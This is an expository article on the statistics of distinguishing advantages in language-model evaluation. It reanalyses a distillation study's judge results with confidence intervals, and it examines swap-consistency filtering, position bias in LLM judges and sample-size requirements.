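# Confidence intervals and significance tests for small distinguishing advantages in machine learning evaluation

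## What a distinguishing advantage measures

A distinguishing advantage measures how much better than chance a judge can tell the outputs of two sources apart. In machine learning, the sources are usually two language models, often an original and an imitation of it. The judge can be a trained classifier, a language model following written instructions, or a person. The advantage ranges from zero, for a judge that does no better than a coin toss, to 1/2, for a judge that is never wrong.

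Evaluations of language models now report distinguishing advantages to three decimal places. In *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation*, Hasan (2026) tested how well a judge could tell a small model from the larger model it imitates. The judge's advantage was 0.158 before the small model trained on the larger one's answers and 0.081 afterwards. An advantage of 0.081 corresponds to a score of 58 percent on a test where guessing gives 50. Hasan reads the drop as better imitation, which may well be right, but chance alone can move a score by several points on a test with a few hundred questions.

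### The guessing game

The number comes from a simple game.

1. An experimenter tosses a fair coin and hides the result from the judge.
2. On heads the experimenter takes an output from source A, on tails from source B. If the sources are language models, both get their prompts from the same pool, so that the prompt gives nothing away.
3. The judge sees the output, usually with the prompt, and answers "A" or "B".
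4. The experimenter checks the answer against the coin, and plays many more rounds.

The judge's accuracy is the share of rounds it gets right, and the distinguishing advantage is that accuracy minus 1/2. The coin must be fair because, if 80 percent of the outputs came from A, a judge that always answered "A" would be 80 percent accurate without looking at them.

It helps to split the accuracy in two. Write a for the rate at which the judge answers "A" when the output did come from A, and b for the rate at which it answers "A" when the output came from B. Each source supplies half the rounds, so

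accuracy = a/2 + (1 − b)/2 = 1/2 + (a − b)/2,

and the advantage is (a − b)/2. A judge that answers "A" equally often for both sources has no advantage, however confident its answers look.

### Two conventions, one name

Many authors drop the division by two and call a − b itself the advantage. This doubled convention runs from 0 to 1 and is common in theoretical work. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, use it to prove that a model trained to predict the next token can produce passages that no judge of bounded size can tell from its training text. Their judge outputs 0 or 1, and the advantage is its average output on the model's text minus its average output on real text. Hasan, as well as Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026) in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, also use the word "advantage", but they define it as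 accuracy minus 1/2.

If a judge answers "A" to 58.1 percent of A's outputs and to 41.9 percent of B's, its accuracy is 0.581. Its advantage is 0.081 in the first convention and 0.162 in the doubled one. Suppose one team reports 0.158 for a model before fine-tuning, as accuracy minus 1/2, and another team reports 0.162 for the same model after fine-tuning, in the doubled convention. A reader who compared the two numbers directly would conclude that fine-tuning achieved nothing or did slight harm. On a common scale, the advantage fell by about half, from 0.158 to 0.081. Thresholds cause the same problem, because a model that has to stay below 0.10 passes with 0.081 and fails with 0.162 on identical data. The safest check is to find the accuracy and subtract 1/2. If a source gives no accuracy, the value alone identifies the convention only when it is above 1/2, because it must then be doubled.

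Definitions also differ in whether they keep the sign. Hasan's formula takes the absolute value, so accuracies of 0.55 and 0.45 both give an advantage of 0.05. The reason, which Cao and Vempala give for their own definition, is that a judge that is reliably wrong becomes a good judge once all its answers are reversed. But on a finite set of rounds, a judge with no ability will also score a little above or below one half, and the absolute value makes both results positive. The signed advantage, accuracy minus 1/2, distinguishes the two.

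### What one judge can establish about two sources

A judge's advantage is limited by how far apart the two sources are. The standard measure of this is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The outputs to which a particular judge answers A form one such event, with probability a under the first source and b under the second. So a − b can never exceed the total variation distance, and the advantage can never exceed half of it. The lecture slides *Indistinguishability and Semantic Security* (2009) define the distance between two sources as the largest difference a − b over all possible adversaries.

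In an invented example, two models answer the request "Name a color". Model A gives "blue" 60 percent of the time, "red" 30 and "green" 10. Model B gives "blue" 40 percent of the time, "red" 40 and "green" 20. The probability of "blue" differs by 0.2 between the models, and no event differs by more, so the total variation distance is 0.2. The best judge answers "A" only when the output is one that A produces more often than B, which here is "blue". It is right in 60 percent of rounds, so its advantage is 0.10, which is the limit of half the total variation distance.

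A cruder judge might answer "A" to both "blue" and "green". Then a is 0.7, b is 0.6, and the advantage is 0.05. An experimenter who has only this judge can conclude that the total variation distance is at least 0.10, but cannot tell how much larger it is. The same is generally true with real text, where nobody can list the probabilities of all possible answers. Sampling error aside, a judge's performance gives a lower bound on the distance but no upper bound, because a better judge may exist.

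The factor of two holds when the judge sees a single output. Hasan's advantage of 0.081 comes from side-by-side comparisons of two outputs, so it does not imply a distance of at least 0.162.

Could one test for the distance directly? Mitropolsky and colleagues define a "statistical" form of imitation that would require it to be small for every possible distribution of preceding conversation, and they remark that there is no good way to test this, since the possible contexts are infinitely many. (They state the requirement in terms of the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences over all outputs and equals twice the total variation distance. In the color example it is 0.4. So the same gap between two sources can appear as 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4.)

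An upper bound on the advantage requires knowing the probabilities themselves. Cao and Vempala derive one from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, an average difference between the logarithms of two distributions' probabilities. For documents of n tokens and a judge that looks at k consecutive tokens, they show that a − b is at most the square root of (k/2n) times that divergence. Their proof can use the divergence because training on next-token prediction reduces it. An evaluator who sees only a closed model's output text cannot compute the divergence.

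For practical reasons, Hasan limits the claim to a stated class of judges. A student model is indistinguishable from its teacher at level ε if no judge in the class reaches an advantage above ε on a stated distribution of prompts, given at most q queries to the hidden source and a computing budget t. These limits are part of the definition of the judge class. Because nobody can run every judge in the class, Hasan uses the largest advantage among the judges that the study ran. This is again a lower bound, now on the maximum for the class, and Hasan cautions that a low advantage for one judge does not imply a low one for every class worth considering.

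### From cryptography to model evaluation

Judge classes come from cryptography. In *Probabilistic Encryption*, Goldwasser and Micali (1984) wanted to send a single secret bit so that an eavesdropper with limited computing power could do no better than guess. Their imagined sender objects even to an adversary who is right 51 percent of the time, which is an advantage of 0.01. They say that a circuit ε-approximates a yes-or-no property if it answers correctly in at least a fraction 1/2 + ε of cases. The property is safe to build on if circuits that achieve even a slight ε must grow faster than any polynomial in the length of the numbers involved. Goldwasser and Micali show that one property from number theory meets this standard, assuming that the well-known problem of deciding quadratic residuosity is hard.

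The result covers all small circuits, including ones nobody has thought of. Evaluators of language models use the same score, but without such a proof. They have only a few judges and a finite number of outputs, so they face a statistical problem that Goldwasser and Micali did not have.

Researchers use the score in several settings. In distillation, where a smaller student model learns from a larger teacher's answers, the score measures how much of the difference between student and teacher remains. In the imitation games of Mitropolsky and colleagues, a language model talks to an unknown partner, which is either a second copy of itself or another model instructed to imitate it. The imitator passes at tolerance ε if the judging model identifies its partner correctly with probability at most 1/2 + ε. The experiments pair nine language models. Membership inference asks whether a given record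 was part of a model's training data, so the two sources are records inside and outside the training set. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat et al., 2026) applies the idea to identifying which teacher a distilled model learned from.

Audits of model interfaces check whether a paid interface runs the model that the provider advertises. *Forty Questions* (2026) does this with 96 requests for one-word answers, such as "Name a smell" or "Name a villain", and a classifier that compares the replies with answer counts from 94 known models. Guessing succeeds one time in 94, so subtracting 1/2 from the classifier's accuracy would not measure its advantage over guessing. With only two candidate models, the audit becomes the guessing game, and subtracting 1/2 is correct.

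### The statistics of a finite number of rounds

If a judge gets 58 of 100 rounds right, its estimated advantage is 0.08. Its true advantage is what it would show over endlessly many rounds with fresh prompts and outputs. The difference between the two is the sampling error, which can be large. A judge that guesses by tossing a coin will get 58 or more right in about one out of fifteen 100-round runs.

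The standard error is the typical size of the sampling error. For a judge with accuracy p over n independent rounds, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is roughly 0.5/√n when p is near 1/2. That gives 0.05 for 100 rounds, 0.025 for 400 and 0.016 for 1,000. Halving the standard error requires four times as many rounds. Subtracting 1/2 from the accuracy does not change the standard error, but the doubled convention doubles both the estimate and its standard error.

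A 95 percent confidence interval comes from a rule that, over many repetitions of the experiment, produces a range containing the true value 95 percent of the time. The simplest rule adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors from the estimate. For 58 right out of 100, the range is 0.08 ± 0.097, or about −0.02 to 0.18. These 100 rounds are equally compatible with a judge that has no ability and with one whose advantage is 0.158.

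One can also test how badly the data fit a specific claim, called the null hypothesis. Here it would usually be that the true advantage is zero. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as far from expectation as the observed one. For 58 out of 100 it is about 0.13, counting deviations in both directions. The usual rule is to reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05, so this result does not establish that the judge does better than chance. The p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, though people often read it that way, and a p-value of 0.13 is poor evidence that the advantage is zero.

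How strongly a nonsignificant result counts against a real advantage depends on the test's power, which is the probability that it rejects the null hypothesis when a real effect of a given size exists. Suppose the judge's true accuracy is 0.58, an advantage of 0.08 over chance. With 100 rounds, significance at the 0.05 level requires at least 61 right answers (or at most 39), and this judge reaches 61 only about 30 percent of the time. An evaluator would therefore miss the advantage in most such experiments. With 400 rounds, the power rises to nearly 90 percent.

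### The Hasan study

Hasan, at Michigan Technological University, set out to show that a student model can match its teacher in meaning and still be distinguishable from it. The teacher is Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open model with about three billion parameters, and the student is Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, from the same family, with about half a billion. Hasan used 5,000 prompts from controlled templates in ten categories, including reasoning, coding, summarization, formatting instructions, questions near a safety boundary, and prompts with typos or other noise. Hasan does not present the prompts as typical of what users ask, and limits the claims to this set.

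Hasan split 5,000 prompts into 4,000 for training and 1,000 for testing, with the same mix of categories in each set. The teacher answered all of them at low temperature, to limit random variation in the wording. Hasan then fine-tuned the student on the teacher's 4,000 training answers with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. An embedding model scored how similar the student's answers were in meaning to the teacher's, with a maximum score of 1. On the test prompts, the similarity rose from 0.788 to 0.862 after fine-tuning.

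The test that produced 0.158 and 0.081 uses a third model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, as the judge. Because it comes from a different model family, it is less likely to share the quirks of either Qwen model. The judge reads a prompt with two responses, one from the teacher and one from the student, and guesses which is the teacher's. The coin flip in the guessing game now determines the order of the responses. Because language models often favor the first response, Hasan ran each pair in both orders and kept only the pairs on which the judge picked the same response twice. This is called the swap-consistency filter, and its coverage is the share of pairs it keeps.

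Before fine-tuning, the filter kept 64.4 percent of the pairs, and the judge correctly identified the teacher in 65.8 percent of those. After fine-tuning, the filter kept 53.4 percent, and the judge was right on 58.1 percent of those. Subtracting 1/2 gives advantages of 0.158 and 0.081. Both describe only the pairs that passed the filter, and those pairs differ between the two students, so the difference in advantage may partly reflect which pairs were kept. Hasan also trained classifiers as judges for the Qwen models and for a second teacher and student from the Llama family, but the pairwise test covers only Qwen.

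Hasan concludes from the pairwise result that fine-tuning reduced the advantage by about 49 percent, and that the student is still modestly distinguishable because the remaining advantage of 0.081 is above zero. Both are claims about the true advantages, so sampling error could make either one wrong. The study reports no confidence interval or significance test for either claim. The limitations section lists confidence intervals and larger held-out sets among possible future extensions.

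The breakdown by category calls for even more caution. Hasan reports that the advantage remaining after fine-tuning is largest for formatting, noisy, technical and coding prompts, while results for safety-boundary, ambiguous, general and summarization prompts are closer to chance. But only 60 of the 1,000 held-out prompts are in the noisy category. If the filter kept them at the overall rate, about 32 judgments remain, with a standard error of about 0.09, which is larger than the overall advantage.

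### How many pairs did the judge see?

Calculating any interval for these results requires the number of pairs, which the paper does not state for the pairwise test. The published figures fit 500, 800 and 1,000 pairs equally well. The natural assumption is 1,000, one for each held-out prompt. In that case, the coverage figures correspond to 644 and 534 pairs kept, and the only counts of right answers that round to the published accuracies are 424 and 310.

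| Student | Coverage | Accuracy | Advantage | Right answers if 1,000 pairs | If 800 pairs | If 500 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.644 | 0.658 | 0.158 | 424 of 644 | 339 of 515 | 212 of 322 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.534 | 0.581 | 0.081 | 310 of 534 | 248 of 427 | 155 of 267 |

The paper's other figures are mixed evidence on whether the judge saw 500 or 1,000 pairs. Hasan's rates of student-teacher agreement on refusing a request are given to four decimals, always ending in zero, and several are odd thousandths, such as 0.8610. Such values are possible with 1,000 prompts but not with 500, so at least one measurement used the whole held-out set. But the trained classifiers' category-wise accuracies are exactly the fractions that 200 of the held-out prompts would give, which suggests that Hasan sometimes tested on a subsample. There is also a mild reason to take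 500 seriously, because if the judge saw 1,000 pairs, all four counts in the table are even, a coincidence with a probability of about one in sixteen.

The paper's code and data should show whether the number of pairs is 1,000 or 500, but the address it gives for their GitHub repository did not open in October 2026, and searches found no copy. The number is still more likely to be 1,000, but not by enough to rely on that figure alone. If it is 500, every standard error for these two advantages is about 1.41 times as large as a calculation with 1,000 pairs would give.

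## How the judging format changes the number

The number of pairs in Hasan's test affects only how precisely it estimates an advantage, while the test's format determines what that advantage measures. The same judge, applied to the same two models, can have an advantage of 0.08 in one format and about 0.03 in another, even without sampling error. A confidence interval for the first value provides little information about the second, so an evaluator has to choose the format before calculating an interval.

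### One response or two

The judge sees one response in the basic guessing game and two in Hasan's pairwise test. The pairwise judge has more information, so scores from the two formats aren't directly comparable, even though random guessing gives 50 percent in both.

An ideal judge does at least as well with two responses as with one, because it can ignore the second, and it can usually do better. Suppose two invented models answer "Name a color". A says blue, red and green 60, 30 and 10 percent of the time, and B says them 40, 40 and 20 percent of the time. Blue is the most typical of A, then red, then green, so a judge that sees one answer from each model does best by attributing the more A-like answer to A. This rule is right in 42 percent of rounds and wrong in 20 percent. In the other 38 percent, the two answers are the same and the judge can only guess, so its accuracy is 0.42 + 0.19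 = 0.61. Its advantage is therefore 0.11, up from 0.10 with single answers.

The best pairwise advantage is at most twice the best single-response advantage, because reversing the roles of the two models replaces two responses, and each replacement changes the probability of any event by at most the total variation distance. The gain depends on how the models differ. The second response adds nothing if A has a rare verbal habit that B lacks, but it nearly doubles the advantage if each model has its own equally rare habit.

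Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, gives a simple model between these extremes. In this model, the judge scores every response by how much it resembles the teacher's writing. Each model's scores follow a bell curve of the same width, and the teacher's curve is centered d′ standard deviations higher. Lesmes, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds*, use d′ as a common scale for yes-or-no and forced-choice tasks.

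With single responses, the best cutoff lies halfway between the two centers, and the judge is right with probability Φ(d′/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With pairs, the judge picks the higher score. The difference between two scores has mean d′ and standard deviation √2, so the judge is right with probability Φ(d′/√2). A pairwise accuracy of 0.581 therefore implies d′/√2 = 0.204 and d′ = 0.289. On single responses the same judge would have an accuracy of Φ(0.145), or about 0.557. The advantage falls from 0.081 to 0.057, and for any small advantage the ratio is close to √2. (The 0.581 comes from filtered pairs, so this shows the size of the conversion and does not estimate what Hasan's judge would achieve on single responses.)

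The assumption of equal widths often fails in human detection tasks, because perception varies more when the target is present, as *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time* explains. For language models, Hasan's trained classifiers allow a rough check, because the study reports both their accuracy on single responses and their area under the ROC curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random response from one source above a random response from the other, so it equals the accuracy the same classifier would have on pairs if the two responses answered unrelated prompts. For classifiers built on DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, the formula comes close to the reported AUC.

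| Student | Accuracy on single responses | Pairwise accuracy from the formula | Published AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before fine-tuning | 0.778 | 0.860 | 0.868 |
| Qwen, after | 0.598 | 0.637 | 0.658 |
| Llama, before | 0.649 | 0.706 | 0.702 |
| Llama, after | 0.545 | 0.564 | 0.566 |

For the classifiers built on RoBERTa, a related model, the AUC is 0.02 to 0.04 above the value the formula gives in all four cases. One likely reason is that a judge of single responses needs a cutoff, which lowers accuracy if it is badly placed, while comparing two responses needs no cutoff. For the fine-tuned Llama student, the RoBERTa classifier's accuracy is 0.499, which is chance level, but its AUC is 0.527.

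Prompted language models follow the formula much less well. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan et al., 2026) tested whether models can recognize their own writing, either from a single response or by choosing between their own response and another model's. It estimated each model's accuracy against a rival of equal strength. Over 23 model configurations, mean accuracy was 0.599 with pairs and 0.540 with single responses, whereas the formula predicts about 0.57 for single responses. Qwen 3.0 80B fell from 0.784 with pairs to 0.514 with single responses. GPT 4.1 rose from 0.530 to 0.601, which could not happen with an ideal judge.

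St. Amand and colleagues suggest that pairs usually help because the model sees twice as much text and can isolate the stylistic differences. But models also tend to claim whichever text seems better as their own, which can push accuracy on pairs below chance when the rival writes better. With single responses, some models accept or reject nearly everything, so their accuracy is near one half even if they could have told the two texts apart side by side. An evaluator who wants the single-response advantage for judges like these has to measure it directly.

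### What the swap-consistency filter does

The measured advantage rises when an evaluation keeps only the pairs where the judge chose the same response in both orders, even if the judge has no position bias.

Suppose the judge is right with probability 1/2 + a in each order, and its two verdicts on a pair are independent. It is then right twice with probability (1/2 + a)² and wrong twice with probability (1/2 − a)². The filter keeps both kinds of pair, so

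coverage = (1/2 + a)² + (1/2 − a)² = 1/2 + 2a².

The accuracy on the kept pairs is (1/2 + a)² divided by the coverage. Subtracting 1/2 and simplifying gives

filtered advantage = 2a/(1 + 4a²),

which is nearly 2a when a is small. A judge with an advantage of 0.05 keeps 50.5 percent of the pairs and has a filtered advantage of 0.099. The models are no easier to tell apart than before. The filter has in effect let the judge answer every question twice and skip those on which its answers conflict.

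Real verdicts are rarely independent, since some pairs are easy and the judge gets them right in either order. If the judge always chose the same response twice, the coverage would be 1 and the filter would change nothing. But one relation holds in every case. On a dropped pair, the judge picked the teacher's response in one order and the student's in the other, so exactly one of its two verdicts was right. Its accuracy on dropped pairs is one half, and they add nothing to the advantage. Averaging over all pairs and both orders therefore gives

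whole-sample advantage = coverage × filtered advantage.

The identity needs no assumption about independence or position bias. It requires only that the judge always chooses one of the two responses.

The whole-sample advantage is 0.644 × 0.158 = 0.102 before fine-tuning and 0.534 × 0.081 = 0.043 afterwards. The number of pairs is unknown but does not affect these results, so 1,000 pairs can serve as an example. After fine-tuning, the judge would have been right twice on 310 pairs, wrong twice on 224, and right once on 466. That makes 620 + 466 = 1,086 right verdicts out of 2,000, an accuracy of 0.543.

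| Format | Advantage before fine-tuning | Advantage after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that passed the filter | 0.158 | 0.081 |
| All pairs, both orders | 0.102 | 0.043 |
| Single responses, by the Gaussian formula | about 0.07 | about 0.03 |

The choice of format also changes the apparent effect of fine-tuning. The advantage fell by 49 percent with the filter and by about 57 percent on the whole sample. The filter understates the relative improvement because it divides each advantage by the coverage, which multiplies it by 1.55 for the original student and by 1.87 for the fine-tuned one. In absolute terms, the fall is larger with the filter (0.077) than without it (0.059).

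The whole-sample advantage fits the guessing game, in which a judge must answer every round. If the judge tosses a coin whenever its two verdicts conflict, its expected advantage is the whole-sample value. The filtered advantage applies to a judge that may decline to answer.

A coverage of 0.534 is low, since a judge that tossed a coin for every verdict would agree with itself on about half the pairs. The verdicts of Hasan's judge need not have been random, though. A judge that decided half the pairs on their text and always chose the first response on the rest would also have a coverage of one half. Counting how often the judge favored each position on the dropped pairs would help distinguish these cases, but Hasan does not report this.

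### How strong position bias can be

Among the dropped pairs, a judge without position bias would choose the first position both times about as often as the second position both times. *BayesJudge* (2026) gives these counts for judges comparing summaries. Claude-Haiku-4.5 chose the second position both times on 794 items and the first position both times on one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was much closer to even, with 68 and 38 respectively. The overall rate of inconsistency also varies widely between judges. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on 1,120 pairs of answers. Reversing the order produced inconsistent verdicts 76.2 percent of the time for Llama3-8B-Instruct and 25.3 percent for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite.

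*What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* (Vijayavallabh, 2026) shows how the order of the answers can affect a comparison between two systems. The study concerns methods that stop a language model from reproducing copyrighted books. To check whether the methods made ordinary answers worse, it used language models to judge which of two answers to a prompt was better, in both orders and with ties allowed. The judge chosen in advance, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, gave the same verdict in both orders on only 29 to 37 percent of items, depending on the method. With this judge, one set of 500 answers won 24 comparisons when it came first and 261 when it came second. Gemma-2-27b-it gave the same verdict in both orders on 78 to 85 percent of items. Larger judges were not always more consistent. The figure was 35 to 42 percent for Mixtral-8x7B and 63 to 71 percent for the smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

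Position bias may not cancel out even when the same judge compares two systems in the same order. Vijayavallabh expected it to raise or lower both methods' scores together, but averaging over both orders left one method's gain almost unchanged, at 0.1045 instead of 0.110, and cut the other's from 0.097 to 0.040. The difference between them grew from 0.013 to 0.0645. Vijayavallabh tentatively suggests that the second method's text was often nearly identical to the text it competed with, so the judge had little besides order to distinguish them. A distilled student can create the same problem, because good imitation also produces pairs of similar texts.

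A judge's position bias can differ between tasks, so an evaluator cannot measure it on one task and subtract it on another. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, had six language models compare school texts for readability and student essays for quality. GPT-5.4-mini's inconsistent verdicts favored the first text 97 percent of the time on the readability task but only 3 percent of the time on the essays.

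### Whether to filter

The argument for filtering is that position alone cannot explain a verdict that favors the same response in both orders. Position bias can also hide a real ability to tell the models apart. A judge that always picks the first response has a whole-sample advantage of zero, even if it would do well if it based its verdicts on the text. If the only question is whether the texts contain a usable difference, the kept pairs may show it more clearly.

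Averaging over both orders removes much of the problem, however. A preference for the first position helps the judge when the teacher's response comes first and hurts it when that response comes second. If the two effects are equal, they cancel in the whole-sample advantage but not in the filtered one. Suppose position adds b to the accuracy in one order and subtracts b in the other, with independent verdicts as before. The coverage becomes 1/2 + 2a² − 2b², so a larger bias lowers the coverage and raises the filtered advantage. For example, a judge that is right 95 percent of the time when the teacher comes first and 15 percent of the time when it comes second has a whole-sample advantage of 0.05. The filter keeps 18.5 percent of the pairs, and the judge is right on 77 percent of those, for a filtered advantage of 0.27. An unbiased judge with the same whole-sample advantage would have a filtered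 advantage of 0.10.

The more serious objection is that filtering changes which pairs the result describes. Brocai and Becker sorted their pairs by how far apart human raters had placed the two texts. On the readability task, GPT-5.4-mini gave consistent verdicts on 66 percent of the closest quarter of pairs and 96 percent of the furthest quarter. All six judges were less consistent on close pairs, in both tasks. They were judging quality, not authorship, but if the same holds for teacher identification, the filter tends to discard the pairs on which the student imitated the teacher well. It would discard more of them for a better student, which fits the fall in Hasan's coverage after fine-tuning. Both published advantages would then give too much weight to pairs on which the student imitated the teacher poorly.

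The effect of such a selection can be large. In Vijayavallabh's main comparison, on corrected texts, the difference between the two methods was 0.0505 over all 500 prompts. On the 62 prompts where the judge was consistent about both methods, it was 0.121. (The identity above does not connect these figures, because the judge could declare a tie and each figure compares two methods.)

Several alternatives keep every pair. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends recording an inconsistent verdict as a tie. If a tie counts as half a right answer, the result equals the whole-sample advantage. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) splits each pair of verdicts into a preference for the content and a preference for the position. If choosing the first response is coded as +1 and choosing the second as −1, half the difference between the two verdicts measures content, and half their sum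 measures position. For a judge that must choose, the average content score is the whole-sample advantage in the doubled convention. *DIAL* (2026) notes that statistical models of paired comparisons can also estimate the order effect as a parameter.

The whole-sample advantage is better for comparing two students because it covers the same prompts for both. A study that has filtered its pairs can still provide this figure if it publishes the coverage. Without the coverage, a reader cannot tell whether a filtered advantage of 0.081 corresponds to a whole-sample advantage of 0.08 or 0.02.

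## A confidence interval for one advantage

Once an evaluator has chosen the format, the evidence for an advantage consists of two counts, the number of verdicts n and the number of correct verdicts k. If the prompts are drawn independently from one pool and no verdict affects another, k follows a binomial distribution with parameters n and p, where p is the judge's true accuracy. Subtracting 1/2 from both ends of an interval for p gives an interval for the signed advantage. Prompts that share a template may not be independent, and dependence usually makes the intervals below too narrow.

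### Three formulas

The rule of adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives the normal or Wald interval:

p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n),

where p̂ = k/n is the observed accuracy and z is 1.96 for 95 percent. Its weak point is that it calculates the standard error from the estimate. A judge that is right every time has an estimated standard error of zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point, however few rounds there were.

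The Wilson interval calculates the standard error from each candidate value instead. It contains every p for which the observed accuracy lies within z standard errors, √(p(1 − p)/n), of p. Solving the resulting quadratic equation gives the version in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026):

center = (p̂ + z²/2n)/(1 + z²/n)

half-width = z/(1 + z²/n) × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²).

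The Wilson interval for the advantage is centered at (p̂ − 1/2)/(1 + z²/n). This is closer to zero than the estimate p̂ − 1/2, but the difference is less than 1 percent of the estimate once n passes 400. The interval excludes zero exactly when the usual normal test rejects the hypothesis that the judge is guessing.

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. Its lower limit is the accuracy at which k or more right answers would have a probability of 2.5 percent, and its upper limit is the accuracy at which k or fewer would. For a judge that makes no errors in n rounds, the upper limit on its error rate is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), a formula that *Scoring What Matters* (2026) applies to samples in which two models never disagree. After 40 rounds without an error, this upper limit is 8.8 percent.

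*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) compared how often these intervals contain the true accuracy. The Wald interval always did so less than 95 percent of the time, and did worst with small samples and high accuracies. The Wilson interval's coverage was usually within 2.5 percentage points of 95 percent, but dropped to 89 percent for 11 observations and a true accuracy of 0.95. Clopper–Pearson almost always exceeded 95 percent, because its intervals are wider than necessary. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) ran simulations in which the Wilson interval was among the best on a score that penalizes both wide intervals and missing the true value. The Wilson interval is a sensible default, but Clopper–Pearson is preferable when missing the true value is worse than having a wide interval.

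### The intervals for 0.158 and 0.081

If Hasan's judge saw 1,000 pairs, it was right on 310 of the 534 that the filter kept after fine-tuning. Its observed accuracy is 0.5805, so its advantage is 0.0805 before rounding. Since z²/n = 3.84/534 = 0.0072, the Wilson center is 0.0805/1.0072 = 0.0799. The half-width is 0.0417, so the interval runs from 0.038 to 0.122. The Wald interval is 0.039 to 0.122, and the Clopper–Pearson interval is 0.037 to 0.123. The choice of formula hardly matters with this many verdicts and an accuracy this close to one half.

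Before fine-tuning, the judge was right on 424 of 644 kept pairs. The Wilson interval for its advantage has a center of 0.157 and a half-width of 0.037, and runs from 0.121 to 0.194. The next table shows both calculations for the other possible numbers of pairs.

| Pairs judged | Wilson interval before fine-tuning (0.158) | Wilson interval after (0.081) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.121 to 0.194 | 0.038 to 0.122 |
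| 800 | 0.116 to 0.198 | 0.033 to 0.127 |
| 500 | 0.105 to 0.208 | 0.021 to 0.138 |

Every interval excludes zero, so if the verdicts are independent, Hasan is right that the judge could still identify the teacher more often than chance on the pairs that passed the filter. The size of the advantage is far less certain. With 500 pairs, the true value could be as low as 0.021 or as high as 0.138, so the third decimal of 0.081 carries no information and the second carries very little. Judging whether the advantage really fell requires an interval for the difference, because comparing the two columns by eye is unreliable.

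The whole-sample advantage needs a different formula, because a pair now has three possible results. Score a pair 1/2 if the judge was right in both orders, −1/2 if it was wrong in both, and 0 if its verdicts conflicted. The average score is the whole-sample advantage W. With coverage c and N pairs in total, the interval is approximately

W ± 1.96√((c/4 − W²)/N).

For 1,000 pairs, this gives 0.102 ± 0.024 before fine-tuning and 0.043 ± 0.022 afterwards. For 500 pairs, the second interval widens and runs from 0.011 to 0.075. Treating the pair as the unit avoids counting two verdicts on the same responses as independent evidence.

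### How many verdicts a study needs

The half-width of an interval near p = 1/2 is about 0.98/√n, so a half-width of h takes n = 0.96/h² verdicts. Detecting an advantage is a separate aim. To reject guessing at the 0.05 level with 80 percent power, when the true advantage is A and the accuracy p = 1/2 + A, a study needs about

n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84√(p(1 − p)))²/A².

For small advantages this is close to 1.96/A².

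| Aim | Independent verdicts needed |
|---|---|
| 95% half-width of 0.05 | about 384 |
| 95% half-width of 0.02 | about 2,401 |
| 95% half-width of 0.01 | about 9,604 |
| 80% power to detect 0.158 | about 76 |
| 80% power to detect 0.081 | about 297 |
| 80% power to detect 0.02 | about 4,900 |
| 80% power to detect 0.01 | about 19,600 |

About 300 verdicts are enough to show that an advantage of 0.081 exists, but measuring it to within 0.02 takes eight times as many. Detecting an advantage takes twice as many verdicts as estimating it with a confidence interval whose half-width equals the advantage. A study with that half-width will detect the advantage only about half the time, because half of all estimates fall below the true value and their intervals include zero.

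With a swap-consistency filter, the table's sample sizes refer only to the pairs that survive the filter. At a coverage of 0.534, a half-width of 0.02 on the filtered advantage would require about 4,500 pairs before filtering, and 9,000 calls to the judge because each pair is judged in both orders.

The commonly recommended minimum of 1,000 questions for a new evaluation is too low for this purpose. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) bases this recommendation on an example in which 969 questions detect a difference of 0.03 between two models with 80 percent power. The scores in that example are probabilities, and the difference between the models has a variance of 1/9. A right-or-wrong verdict near chance has a variance of 1/4, so detecting an advantage of 0.03 with the same power would take about 2,180 verdicts. With 1,000 verdicts, the smallest advantage a study can detect with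 80 percent power is about 0.044, and the study would miss an advantage of 0.02 about three times in four.

If the judge is a language model that answers with a single word, an evaluator can sometimes get a more precise estimate from the same pairs. Miller suggests replacing the sampled answer with the probability that the model gave to the right one. This keeps the average the same but removes the random variation from sampling. In Miller's example, where the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the variance falls by two thirds. The reduction would be larger for a judge that is unsure about nearly every pair, because its probabilities would be close to 1/2.

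Setting the judge's temperature to zero also removes the random variation, but it can change the quantity being measured. In another of Miller's examples, a model's expected accuracy on true-or-false questions rises from 2/3 to 3/4 when it always gives its most probable answer. Its advantage therefore rises from 0.17 to 0.25, although the model is the same.

### What the absolute value does near zero

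Hasan's definition drops the sign, so a judge that only guesses has a positive advantage on average. For a bell curve centered at zero, the average distance from zero is √(2/π) ≈ 0.8 standard errors. With 25 rounds the standard error is 0.1, so the average is about 0.08. The exact binomial calculation gives 0.081.

So a judge that tossed a coin for 25 rounds would on average get the same advantage as Hasan's judge did after fine-tuning. But Hasan's value comes from far more pairs, and the expected absolute advantage from guessing is only 0.017 for 534 pairs and 0.024 for 267. The bias also shrinks quickly as the true advantage grows, from 0.8 standard errors when the true advantage is zero to 0.17 when it is one standard error and 0.02 when it is two. The two overall results are therefore almost unaffected. But no fixed correction can remove the bias, because it depends on the unknown true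 advantage.

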